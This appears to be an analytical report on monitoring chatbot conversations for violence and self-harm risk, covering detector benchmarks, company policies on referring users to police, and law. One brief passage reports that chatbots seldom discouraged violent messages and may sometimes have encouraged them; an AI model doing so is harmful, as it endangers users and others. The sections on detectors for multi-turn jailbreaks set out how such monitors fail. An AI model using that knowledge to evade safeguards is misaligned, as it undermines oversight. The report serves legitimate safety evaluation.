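Even at this strict threshold, more than a third of the flags for violence were wrong. One difficulty was distinguishing role-play from sincere statements, which took Moore and colleagues many rounds of revising the instructions. The 19 people studied were also deeply troubled. Among ordinary users, true cases would be much rarer, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

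The confirmed messages number at most 151 out of 391,562. If users wrote half of all the messages, that is about one in 1,300 of theirs, whereas the Oxford script had a cue in every fifth message. The researchers did not read all the messages that the model did not flag, so the true number is probably higher. Still, explicit statements appear to have been very rare, even among people in serious trouble. Less explicit signs were far more common. The model classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. A monitor that looked only for explicit threats would have found very little, while one that also reacted to strange beliefs would have raised an alert every few minutes.

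Gemini received each message with only the three before it, so the method could not have found cues that became worrying only in combination with something from the previous month. The method is adequate for the researchers' purpose, which was to describe these conversations rather than build a detector. But their count of 82 violent messages leaves out any threat that built up through individually harmless remarks.

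The chatbots' replies to these messages were poor evidence of danger. They discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, but discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the violent ones. It is unclear how often they encouraged violence, because the paper gives 17% in one passage and 33.3% in others. The lower figure may be an error, since it nearly matches the share for discouraging violence. Counting a chatbot's warnings to find users at risk of harming themselves or others would have worked for Adam Raine, but it would have missed most of these violent messages. Four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o, and newer models may respond better.

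The study has no comparison group. Its participants came forward because they had been harmed, many through a support group or after press coverage, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions. The researchers say their 28 descriptions are not meant to be unique to such cases. A mentally well person who writes science fiction with a chatbot might fill months of chats with conscious machines, secret discoveries and declarations of love.

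Moore and colleagues ask AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which similar use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would be more valuable for detection, because researchers could take a pattern from the 19 logs, such as a sudden rise in use combined with talk of persecution, and find out how many people show it and come to no harm.

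## Can detectors raise the alarm early and ignore harmless conversations?

The Oxford researchers scored each model at one fixed point in the conversation and published no results for the version without cues. A company also needs to know how soon its monitor would raise an alert and how many harmless users it would flag. Contests that use old Reddit posts have measured how soon software can detect depression. Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on harmless chatbot conversations and got very different results.

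### Deciding before the next post arrives

eRisk is a yearly contest, held since 2017, for software that identifies people at risk from what they write online. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, describe its depression task. A server releases the discussions that a Reddit user took part in, one at a time and in chronological order. After each discussion the software must either raise an alert or wait, and it gets no new material until it has done so. An alert is final, but software that waits can still raise one later.

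The software has to decide without seeing what the person wrote next. The 2025 test covered 909 users, 102 of whom had depression.

### How ERDE penalises late alerts

The contest's traditional measure is the *early risk detection error*, or ERDE. It assigns a cost to the software's decision about each user and averages the costs, so lower scores are better. In the version that Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, gives, missing a depressed user costs 1, a false alarm costs 0.1296, and leaving a healthy user alone costs nothing. A correct alert after *k* posts costs

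1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

times the cost of a miss, where *o* is a deadline. With a deadline of 50 posts, the cost rises like this:

| Posts read before a correct alert | Cost |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00005 |
| 45 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.993 |
| 60 | 0.99995 |

A correct alert at post 40 adds almost nothing to this score, while one at post 60 adds as much as never noticing the person. Software designed to minimise the score would therefore do best to raise no alerts after about post 55, since a correct one would barely lower the score and a false one would still add 0.13. That is a bad incentive for detecting slow-building threats, because if a user first wrote something alarming at post 70, the best way to keep the score low would be to ignore it.

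The penalties for errors also determine how sure the software should be before raising an alert. Before the deadline, an alert is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the user is depressed, satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.1296, or *p* above about 11.5%. That is close to the share of depressed users in the 2025 test, so flagging everybody should score about as well as flagging nobody. As expected, several entries that flagged everyone scored 0.10 in the official results, and one that raised only about four alerts, one of them correct, scored 0.11. The best entries scored 0.03.

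Parapar and colleagues, who run the contest, acknowledge that the penalty rises too steeply and that the scores are hard to interpret. Since 2019 they have also reported a measure based on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number. The measure reduces F1 according to the median number of posts the software read before its correct alerts. This penalty grows gradually, lowering the score by about 15% at a median of 40 posts and about 23% at 60.

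Other researchers have suggested changing the deadline. One proposal measures delay as a percentage of everything the person wrote, but a live monitor can't know how much more a user will write. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025), a paper from a similar contest, suggests giving each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. That would be fairer to software that detects a gradual change, but someone would have to decide when each person's risk had emerged. They would probably decide after reading the whole history, so hindsight could bias the scoring.

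### The best results, and what "early" means

The best systems need few posts to raise the alarm. The table gives five results from the last two contests, which used different users, so results from the two years aren't directly comparable. Chiu doesn't list the other teams' sensitivity for 2026, but it can be calculated from their precision and F1.

| Year and team | Precision | Sensitivity | Median discussions read before a correct alert |
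|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, HIT-SCIR | 77% | 94% | 8 |
| 2025, FU-TU-DFKI | 17% | 97% | 11 |
| 2026, HUGETIME | 80% | about 86% | 9 |
| 2026, erisk-cedri | 73% | about 77% | 2 |
| 2026, DeepCare | 95% | about 57% | 5 |

HIT-SCIR and HUGETIME had the highest F1 in their years. HIT-SCIR found about 96 of the 102 depressed users and wrongly flagged about 29 of the other 807, a false-alarm rate of roughly 3.5%. FU-TU-DFKI found three more depressed users but flagged about 480 healthy ones. Its developers call their approach "overdiagnosing" in their paper's title (Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025), in *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*). DeepCare's alerts were almost always correct, but it missed more than 40% of depressed users.

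The medians count only the depressed users whom the software found. The most precise version of Chiu's system found 65% of the depressed users, with a median of 8 discussions out of 500, so about a third of all the depressed users had set off an alert by the eighth discussion. Chiu's statement that the system identified the majority of depressed users within the first 2% of their history therefore applies only to the users it found.

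A delay of eight discussions can also last much longer for one user than for another. In the 2025 test, the average depressed user took part in about 398 discussions over more than four and a half years. At that rate, eight discussions take about a month and 50 take seven months. Someone who sends a chatbot 300 messages a day, as Adam Raine may have done, would pass a 50-message deadline within hours. ERDE scores both delays the same, although a parent or doctor would have far less time to act in the second case.

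A more serious problem is that each user has one label for the whole period, which doesn't show when the illness began. An alert after eight discussions could come years before the illness began or long after, and for many users it probably came after. When HIT-SCIR's software ranked everyone by risk from a single discussion each, all of the top ten had depression. Flagging people whose first post already sounds depressed tests how quickly software can recognize depression, but reveals little about whether it can detect someone gradually getting worse.

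*Cogniscope* (2026), a set of tests for software that monitors people's cognitive health, measures how many days detectors take to flag a risk after it begins. It also compares detectors at fixed false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so that none can appear faster just by flagging more people. It can measure the delay because its users are simulated and its designers know when each one's risk began, a date that real chat histories don't include.

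About 11% of the contest's users in 2025 had depression, which is also a far higher share of positive cases than a company would find if it were looking for violence. If only one user in 1,000 were a positive case and the error rates stayed the same, HIT-SCIR's precision would fall from 77% to less than 3%.

### Healthy users who sound depressed

Chiu's trials show why some false alarms are hard to remove. Nine healthy users received a depression probability above 97% within seven discussions with every version of the software. They had written sympathetically about other people's depression or their own past depression. If some of them had indeed been depressed before, it is debatable whether their alerts were false. Every version also missed three depressed users, whose estimated probability never rose above 30%, even after hundreds of discussions. A threshold low enough to catch them would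 presumably flag many healthy people too.

Chiu tried to prevent hasty alerts by making the software wait until its confidence had been high for three discussions in a row. In the trials, this reduced false alarms from 17 to 16 and delayed the typical alert by one discussion. Waiting can prevent a false alarm about a healthy person who has one bad evening, but not about someone who comforts depressed strangers every week.

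He also tried keeping only the posts that resembled symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire. The error roughly doubled, from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter kept the sympathetic posts of healthy users and removed the duller posts in which some depressed users had revealed their condition. OpenAI's safety summaries could have a similar weakness if the software that writes them keeps only remarks that sound serious. The method may still have promise, though, because HIT-SCIR also used a depression questionnaire to select posts, as part of a more elaborate system.

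Some of the contest systems' success may come from differences that have little to do with the content of the posts. In Chiu's training data, depressed users had written about 2.6 times as much text as the others at every stage, and his software uses the number of words as evidence. If a chatbot monitor learned the same rule, it would be more likely to flag anyone who used the chatbot a lot.

### Artificial and real harmless conversations

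Researchers test a detector on harmless conversations to find out how often it raises false alarms. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of these conversations can completely change the result. They studied a detector for conversations in which a user tries to get forbidden content from a chatbot over several messages. It measures how closely a language model's internal calculations for the user's messages resemble its calculations for known unsafe requests. The main version scores the messages three at a time and gives the conversation the highest of these scores.

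Researchers often use *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarise how well such scores separate two groups. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, suppose two unsafe conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe conversation scores higher in five of the six possible unsafe-harmless pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

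Sheta and colleagues compared two sets of harmless conversations with 537 unsafe ones written by people. An AI model wrote the first harmless set, and the second came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best with the AI-written set and then applied it to the WildChat set.

| Harmless conversations | Number | ROC-AUC | Share wrongly flagged |
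|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 183 | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Real | 2,000 | 0.76 | 90.9% |

A company that had tested this detector only on artificial conversations would have expected it to flag about one in eleven harmless conversations, but it would have flagged ten in eleven harmless real ones. An ROC-AUC of 0.76 doesn't show this because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, not at the one the company uses. ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how rare unsafe conversations are, so a detector can have a very high ROC-AUC and very low precision.

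The artificial conversations were polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. Real users also write emotional messages, role-play and discuss subjects close to those a chatbot's usage rules restrict, and many of these messages look more like unsafe ones. Most of the artificial conversations were also only two turns long, while the researchers had matched the real ones in length to the unsafe conversations. A longer conversation gives the detector more chances to find a group of messages that passes the threshold. But length can't be the main reason for the difference, because the share of false alarms rose just as sharply, from 15% to 91%, when the detector gave each whole conversation a single score.

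Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. The researchers found real attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards among the WildChat conversations and kept them because a detector in real use would encounter them too. They don't report how many they found. But such attempts could explain a false-alarm rate of 91% only if most of the 2,000 conversations were unsafe, which is very unlikely.

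Setting the threshold on real conversations helps, but detectors still miss many unsafe ones. When Sheta and colleagues limited false alarms to 10%, the three-message version caught 40% of the unsafe conversations. The best version, which scored each message separately, caught 51%.

The results also depended on the choice of unsafe examples. When the researchers replaced the human-written unsafe conversations with 149 generated by a program, even the best version had an ROC-AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. A detector that recognizes one kind of unsafe conversation may therefore fail to recognize another.

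### The June detector and its harmless examples

A few months earlier, *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) had reported much better results. Its detector, developed at the security company Zscaler, looks for the same kind of conversation. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones, with an ROC-AUC of 0.987. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose AI models in the comparison, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

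After the September study, it matters what those harmless conversations were. Hu and colleagues list the sources of all 8,182:

| Harmless conversations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations (WildChat and ShareGPT) | 3,466 | 42% |
| Artificial conversations on everyday subjects (UltraChat) | 2,937 | 36% |
| Artificial conversations designed to be difficult, such as very long ones or discussions of computer security | 1,246 | 15% |
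| Other collections | 533 | 7% |

At least half of the harmless conversations were artificial, but they made a much more realistic test than polite chats about cooking would have. Hu and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate for each source, so the detector may have done worse on real conversations than on artificial ones. The overall rate of 2.8% means about 230 false alarms. Even if all of them came from the 2,800 WildChat conversations, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about 8% of that group. This is far better than the September detector's 91%. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, the September detector still wrongly flagged 10%, and it missed about half of the unsafe conversations.

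The comparison isn't entirely fair, because four collections that supplied harmless training examples for the June detector also supplied 81% of the harmless conversations in the test. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that repeated or closely overlapped with the training ones, but this doesn't remove a collection's general style. The unsafe examples came from different collections, many of which researchers had created to test safeguards. A detector could therefore classify many conversations correctly based on the kind of collection they came from. Nobody has shown that this detector did so, but it could perform noticeably worse on another company's chats.

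In the test, 41.7% of conversations were unsafe, which helps explain the detector's precision of 95.9% (the share of flagged conversations that were actually unsafe). If only one in 1,000 conversations were unsafe, precision would fall to about 3% with the same error rates.

### When a longer history helps

The detector that Sheta and colleagues studied did worse when it considered more of a conversation at once. Its ROC-AUC was 0.81 when it scored each message separately, 0.76 with three messages at a time and 0.74 with the user's whole side of the conversation. They think harmless messages diluted the evidence from the unsafe ones. The order reversed when they built the detector on a different language model, but even its best ROC-AUC, with the whole conversation, was only 0.59.

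Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a long conversation does help if the detector can give some messages more weight than others. When they replaced the weighting with a simple average of all the messages, the detector's sensitivity fell from 92% to 76% and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. One alarming message in a conversation of 20 makes up only a twentieth of a simple average, whereas the full detector could give it more weight.

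The 2025 eRisk contest tested the same question over much longer periods. Parapar and colleagues scored how well each system ranked users by risk, where 1 meant a perfect ranking of the top hundred places. HIT-SCIR's score rose from 0.58 after one discussion to 0.84 after 100 and 0.90 after 1,000. Another team, UET-Psyche-Warriors, fell from 0.43 to about 0.12 over the same period. Giving a monitor access to a year of chats could therefore make its alerts better or worse, depending on how well it picks out what matters.

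### Forbidden requests and future violence

Both 2026 chatbot detectors look for attempts to get forbidden content rather than predict what the user will do. In Hu and colleagues' training data, a conversation counts as unsafe if the user manipulated the chatbot into writing something harmful. Some of their test collections also count failed attempts. Neither label records what the user did afterward. A bored student who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon would therefore count as unsafe, while a man who tells the chatbot that he will kill his former girlfriend, and asks only for sympathy, might count as safe.

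Such a detector can still help a company prevent its chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. Repeated attempts to get such instructions might also be a cue that a user is planning violence, particularly alongside threats or a grievance. But how strong a cue they are depends on how many people try to get around the safeguards out of curiosity, which neither study measured. The 92% sensitivity to forbidden requests therefore can't replace the 90% sensitivity to future attackers in the earlier invented example.

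The eRisk depression labels are closer to what a self-harm monitor needs, because they describe the person and not just a request. But most people with depression never attempt suicide, so a company with a system that recognised depression perfectly would still have to decide which of those users were in immediate danger.

Harm that builds without any forbidden request is harder to detect. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for conversations in which a chatbot worsens a user's distress without using openly harmful language. Its best version had an ROC-AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, on the same conversations.

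It scores the chatbot's replies, so, like the June and September detectors, it doesn't predict what the user will do. It also has trouble with sympathy, as Chiu's system did. Park and colleagues warn that a reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may get a high risk score because it contains negative words, although it could be what a good counsellor would say. A monitor that raised alerts based on these scores might send reviewers many conversations in which the chatbot was helping.

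## When AI companies report users to the police

Even when a detector correctly flags a threat, people must still decide what to do about it. Telling the police is the most serious step they can take. American law generally allows AI companies to report a threat of violence but doesn't require it, so each company sets its own threshold.

### OpenAI's rule and how it changed

In June 2025 OpenAI's staff found no "credible and imminent planning" in the chats of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, and told nobody outside the company. That August the company wrote that it might contact the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, reported that users were angry to learn this. In February 2026, after the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting the police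 more flexible. The criteria it published in April can cover a user who never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack.

The April rule still requires a risk that is imminent and credible. Reviewers may now conclude that an attack is imminent even if the user has given no date, but OpenAI doesn't explain what they should base that judgment on. A strict reviewer would still not report most slow-building threats, while a lenient one could treat almost any frightening conversation as evidence of an imminent attack.

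An invented example shows what happens to misses and false alarms when a rule demands fewer details. Suppose reviewers see the violent chats of 100 users who will attack someone and 100,000 who won't. Of the attackers, 60% reveal a target, 50% a weapon or other means, and 20% a time. Of the harmless users, who are mostly venting or writing fiction, 10% mention a target, 10% a means and 2% a time. If these details are independent of one another, the results are:

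| Details needed for a referral | Attackers referred (of 100) | Harmless users referred (of 100,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| At least two | 40 | 1,360 | 3% |
| At least one | 84 | 20,620 | 0.4% |

The strictest rule misses 94 out of 100 attackers, while the loosest misses 16 but reports more than 20,000 harmless people to the police. The strictest rule would probably produce more false alarms than the table shows, because a novelist who invents a victim usually invents a weapon and a date too.

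OpenAI's reviewers weigh the whole conversation rather than just counting details, so they may get better results than any row of the table shows. They can do so only if they have other evidence, such as signs of preparation, in place of the missing details.

### What six companies tell their users

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. It draws on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. A user writes to a chatbot to get a reply. Sending the same words to the police changes who receives them and why, so the company has to justify that disclosure separately.

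The researchers drew up eight criteria for a justified referral. Some are *required*, some are *recommended*, and some are *presumptive*, meaning a company may set them aside only under exceptions it has published beforehand.

| Criterion | Strength |
|---|---|
| The harm threatens life or physical safety | Required |
| The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| The person, place or group at risk is identifiable | Presumptive |
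| A person decides, using facts from the conversation, and the company has published which kinds of facts count | Required |
| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm cases don't go to the police | Recommended |
| The company passes on only the information needed | Required |
| The state separately controls any use of the chat to punish its author | Recommended |
| The company publishes its procedure in advance | Required |
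| The company tells the user afterwards, once the danger has passed | Recommended |

The last two rows are parts of one criterion. To decide how strict to be, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of American rules on breaking confidentiality, for health care, stored messages and Californian psychotherapists. All three require some form of urgency, which would normally have made imminence a required criterion. They relaxed it because a strict requirement would rule out reporting someone who has obtained a weapon but hasn't set a date.

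Their exception applies only when the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a person has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. The conversations on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account might have qualified, since they involved a gun accessory and continued talk of shootings. The invented user who asks about a reception desk and a letter to his sister would not qualify, because his messages look like preparation only to a reader who already suspects him.

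Few of the companies' documents come close to these criteria:

| Company | Harm that may lead to a referral | Must it be imminent? | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Violence against others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Only for some referrals | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, and threats to rights or property, among others | Only for some referrals | People may read chats, but Meta doesn't link this to referral |
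| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | People may read chats, but Google doesn't link this to referral |
| xAI | Harm to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | People may read chats, but xAI doesn't link this to referral |

No company says that a threat must have an identifiable target to be reported, and none discloses which facts decide whether it refers a user to the police. OpenAI describes the degree of risk as "imminent and credible" but doesn't say what would establish it. No company says that it tells users after referring them, although five of the six have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data.

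OpenAI compares well with other companies only if its safety post takes priority over its privacy policy. The safety post limits referrals to planned violence, but the later privacy policy allows OpenAI to share information with governments for other reasons, including to protect property. OpenAI doesn't say which document takes priority. Cheon and colleagues chose the safety post, which is more specific. Under the privacy policy, no company limits referrals to threats to life or safety.

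The three people who judged the documents also wrote the study. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements, which suggests they applied their guidelines consistently, but outsiders might have chosen different guidelines. The documents may also differ from what the companies do.

Companies have some reason to be vague about which facts lead to a report. If they published a list, someone planning an attack could read it and leave those facts out of his chats. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies publish the kinds of facts that count but keep the detection software secret. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a careful attacker can already guess that naming a victim and a date could get him reported.

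### The Florida arrest over messages to Claude

In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman over messages she had written to Claude. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately, and twenty hours later that this was the "last chance" and she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, people reviewed them, and the company alerted the authorities. Officers arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she had told them she used Claude like a diary.

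These two messages contain a target, a weapon and a time. Every version of OpenAI's rule would have covered them, and a monitor that judged each message separately could have caught them. The arrest shows that a company can find an explicit threat and act on it. It provides little evidence about whether a company can detect dispersed cues, although someone who uses a chatbot as a diary is the sort of user who might leave them. An explicit threat can also come too late. If the woman had meant her first message literally, Anthropic would have had almost no lead time.

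Dellinger suggests that the case met Anthropic's exception for emergencies that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". Cheon and colleagues read that exception as part of Anthropic's policy on government requests, but in this case the company reported the user without being asked. Its rules for unrequested reports mention serious harm but not imminence, so it is unclear which rule its reviewers applied.

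Prosecutors charged the woman with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. They don't have to show that she would have attacked anyone, so a conviction wouldn't establish whether the alert was correct or a false alarm. Whether a message to a chatbot is a threat at all may also be disputed. Cheon and colleagues point out that some threat laws assume that another person received the words or could have seen them. They propose that a judge review a referred chat before the state punishes the user for the chat itself.

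### Two referrals a day

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. At that level of use, OpenAI made about one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users over the three months. The rate per user is probably lower, because more people use ChatGPT over three months than in any one week.

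At this pace, OpenAI would make around 800 referrals a year. The hypothetical two-stage monitor described earlier, with a billion users, would send police to about 10,000 harmless people, more than ten times as many. OpenAI is evidently much more selective, but it may be so selective that it misses many attackers.

OpenAI says that the referrals help to disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, the company supports this claim with links to two news reports, one on the Brazilian farmer and one on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The company picked these two cases out of more than 200, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

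Governments ask OpenAI for data in emergencies much less often than OpenAI volunteers it. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Police who make an emergency request already suspect that something is wrong. When a company refers a user to the police, its own reviewers form that suspicion, and they have to judge correctly without knowing what the police know.

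In 2025, OpenAI described those reviewers as "a small team" that could ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's article on the overstretched team mentions a worker named Sarah who felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

A rough calculation shows why team size matters for slow-building threats. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 900 million users in a year, reviewers would have 900,000 harmless cases to check. At five minutes a case and 1,600 working hours a year, that would take about 47 people. But five minutes is only enough to read a short exchange. Moore and colleagues studied troubled users whose logs averaged about 20,600 messages. At five seconds a message, reading one log of that length would take more than 28 hours. Reviewers can't do that for many people, so they depend on software to select the messages that matter.

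AI companies may come to depend even more on software to detect threats. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them, and to use automated systems to look for danger. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might then reach "a small, highly vetted team". This would protect most users' privacy, but if the software missed a weak warning sign, a person would be unlikely to find it.

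### What the law allows and requires

The main American law on reporting users to the police is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress wrote with services such as e-mail in mind. It generally forbids a provider to reveal the content of private messages. But as Cheon and colleagues explain, a provider may tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Companies that find child sexual abuse material must report it.

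If the Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception suits explicit threats much better than slow-building ones. A company would struggle to argue that six months of worsening messages, with no specified date or victim, had become an emergency on a particular day. The December ruling on the Tumbler Ridge logs showed that it isn't settled whether the Act covers chatbots. If it doesn't, neither the exception nor the Act's general ban on disclosure applies, and companies' own policies matter more.

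Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, also has an emergency exception. It lets a company disclose information without consent to someone who needs it because of a threat to a person's life, health or security. The company must then promptly write to the person whose information it disclosed to tell them. This notice protects people whom the company has misjudged, though it could also alert someone who is about to attack.

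California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. New York has a similar law, and neither law requires operators to call the police.

Therapists in California have a stronger duty because of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the state's supreme court decided in 1976. A student had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and released him. About two months later he killed the woman, whom nobody had warned. The court held that when a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The legal scholar Lior, whom Cheon and colleagues cite, proposed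 in 2026 that AI companies could owe a narrow duty of this kind, which courts would apply case by case.

### Arguments for reporting more users

Supporters of a lower threshold can point to the severity of the harm. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, and a call to the police seems a small burden by comparison, even if the chance of an attack is low. Cheon and colleagues conclude that the case depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold.

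*Tarasoff* supports an obligation to act on some private disclosures, but it doesn't justify a much lower threshold for acting. The patient had revealed whom he meant to kill, and California's later statute on therapists' liability covers serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. A similar duty for AI companies would clearly apply to the Florida analyst who named his former girlfriend, but probably not to a user who left only scattered cues.

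Therapists also know much more about the people they report. They can ask a patient whether he owns a gun and see him again the following week, while OpenAI's reviewers must judge strangers from text. In *Tarasoff*, a report to the police didn't save the victim, so a company that copied the therapist's duty would also have to consider warning the person in danger. The company may have no way to do that if the chat mentions only "my ex".

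### Arguments against reporting more users

The most direct harm is to people who were never going to hurt anyone. The legal scholar Marks warned in 2019 that automated suicide detection on social media could lead to confrontations with police and needless involuntary hospital stays. Nobody can yet say how often AI companies' referrals to police end badly, because the companies publish almost nothing about their errors. If the Brazilian farmer was harmless, his weeks in custody are an example of such harm.

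Even rare accidents could outweigh the benefit if the police visited enough harmless people. In the invented Tumbler Ridge example, it took either 250 or 25,000 visits to save one life, depending on how many similar accounts there were. If one visit in 1,000 led to a death, the visits would cause one death for every four lives they saved in the first case, and 25 deaths for every life they saved in the second.

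More reports can also slow the police down. The best evidence comes from the mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI alone sent 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. A 2024 Stanford study of that system, cited by Cheon and colleagues, found problems with the quality of reports and more reports than law enforcement could handle. An illegal image is usually easier to recognise than an intention to commit violence, so vague referrals about violence might be even harder to sort. But OpenAI makes only about two violence referrals a day across many countries, far too few to overwhelm the police. The volume would become a problem if a new law or fear of lawsuits pushed companies to report every doubtful case.

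Users may also stop confiding in chatbots. Cheon and colleagues cite research by Penney showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. This evidence is indirect, because reading an encyclopaedia is quite different from discussing one's own violent thoughts. A more relevant 2019 study found that fear of coercive treatment can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. That is a good argument for OpenAI's decision in 2025 not to send self-harm cases to the police.

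The monitor would also become less effective if users stopped talking openly. Suppose a lower threshold let the company catch 60% of the dangerous users who talk openly, up from 40%, but a third of those users stopped doing so. The company would still catch only 40% of the original group, with more false alarms than before. Some users aren't deterred. The Tumbler Ridge attacker kept describing violence on a second account after OpenAI banned her, and the Florida woman wrote to Claude a year after news sites reported that a rival company might call the police. But nobody can count the users who are deterred, because they leave no messages.

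A company can respond to weaker evidence without involving the police. Cheon and colleagues would normally reserve referrals for imminent threats to an identifiable target. In other cases, they would use warnings, account restrictions and advice about counselling. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. For adults, the company has announced a feature that lets users choose someone to contact when they may need support. The feature could help a person frightened by his own thoughts, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to sign up.

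## How to test a monitor and review an incident fairly

A company considering reporting more users to the police needs to know how many more attackers it would catch and how many more harmless people it would report. It can estimate both by running its monitor on old conversations, as long as neither the software nor the reviewers have access to what the users did afterward. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a threat monitor. Researchers who test AI forecasters have worked out much of the method, because they also judge predictions against past events. They did not study threats in chats, so applying their findings to monitors is an inference.

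### Replaying old conversations in time order

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster about the future, waiting, and then scoring the answers. A company could test its monitor this way by recording the alerts and checking a few years later which users had attacked someone. But attacks are so rare that collecting enough cases might take a very long time, and the company could not ignore a serious alert just to see what happened. A quicker method is a *backtest*, in which the system receives only the information available on a past date and predicts what happened next.

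Before a backtest, the company should settle everything that affects an alert, including the software, its instructions, how much history it reads and the threshold. If engineers can change the threshold after seeing the results, they can always find a setting that catches the known attackers. The company then feeds in each account's messages in order and records the date of every alert. *FutureSim* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, similarly adds news articles to a folder one day at a time, and the forecaster can read only what is in the folder.

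The same rule has to cover everything else the monitor can look up. If the company discovered in February that an account belonged to a banned user, the monitor must not have that fact when it reads the messages from October. Later information gets in easily. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used search engines' date filters to look for pages from before each forecasting question opened. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. Some sites had updated an old page, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article.

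El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaked information with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 questions, an AI model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked major information, so its apparent skill came almost entirely from the leaks. The researchers recommend using frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages. A company would need similar copies of its notes about users and its links between accounts.

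The choice of cases can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test made in 2025 from questions with known answers could include this one only if she had already died. Chat histories have a similar weakness, because an attacker's messages stop at the attack or the arrest, while most harmless users keep writing. The company should therefore cut off the harmless histories at similar points.

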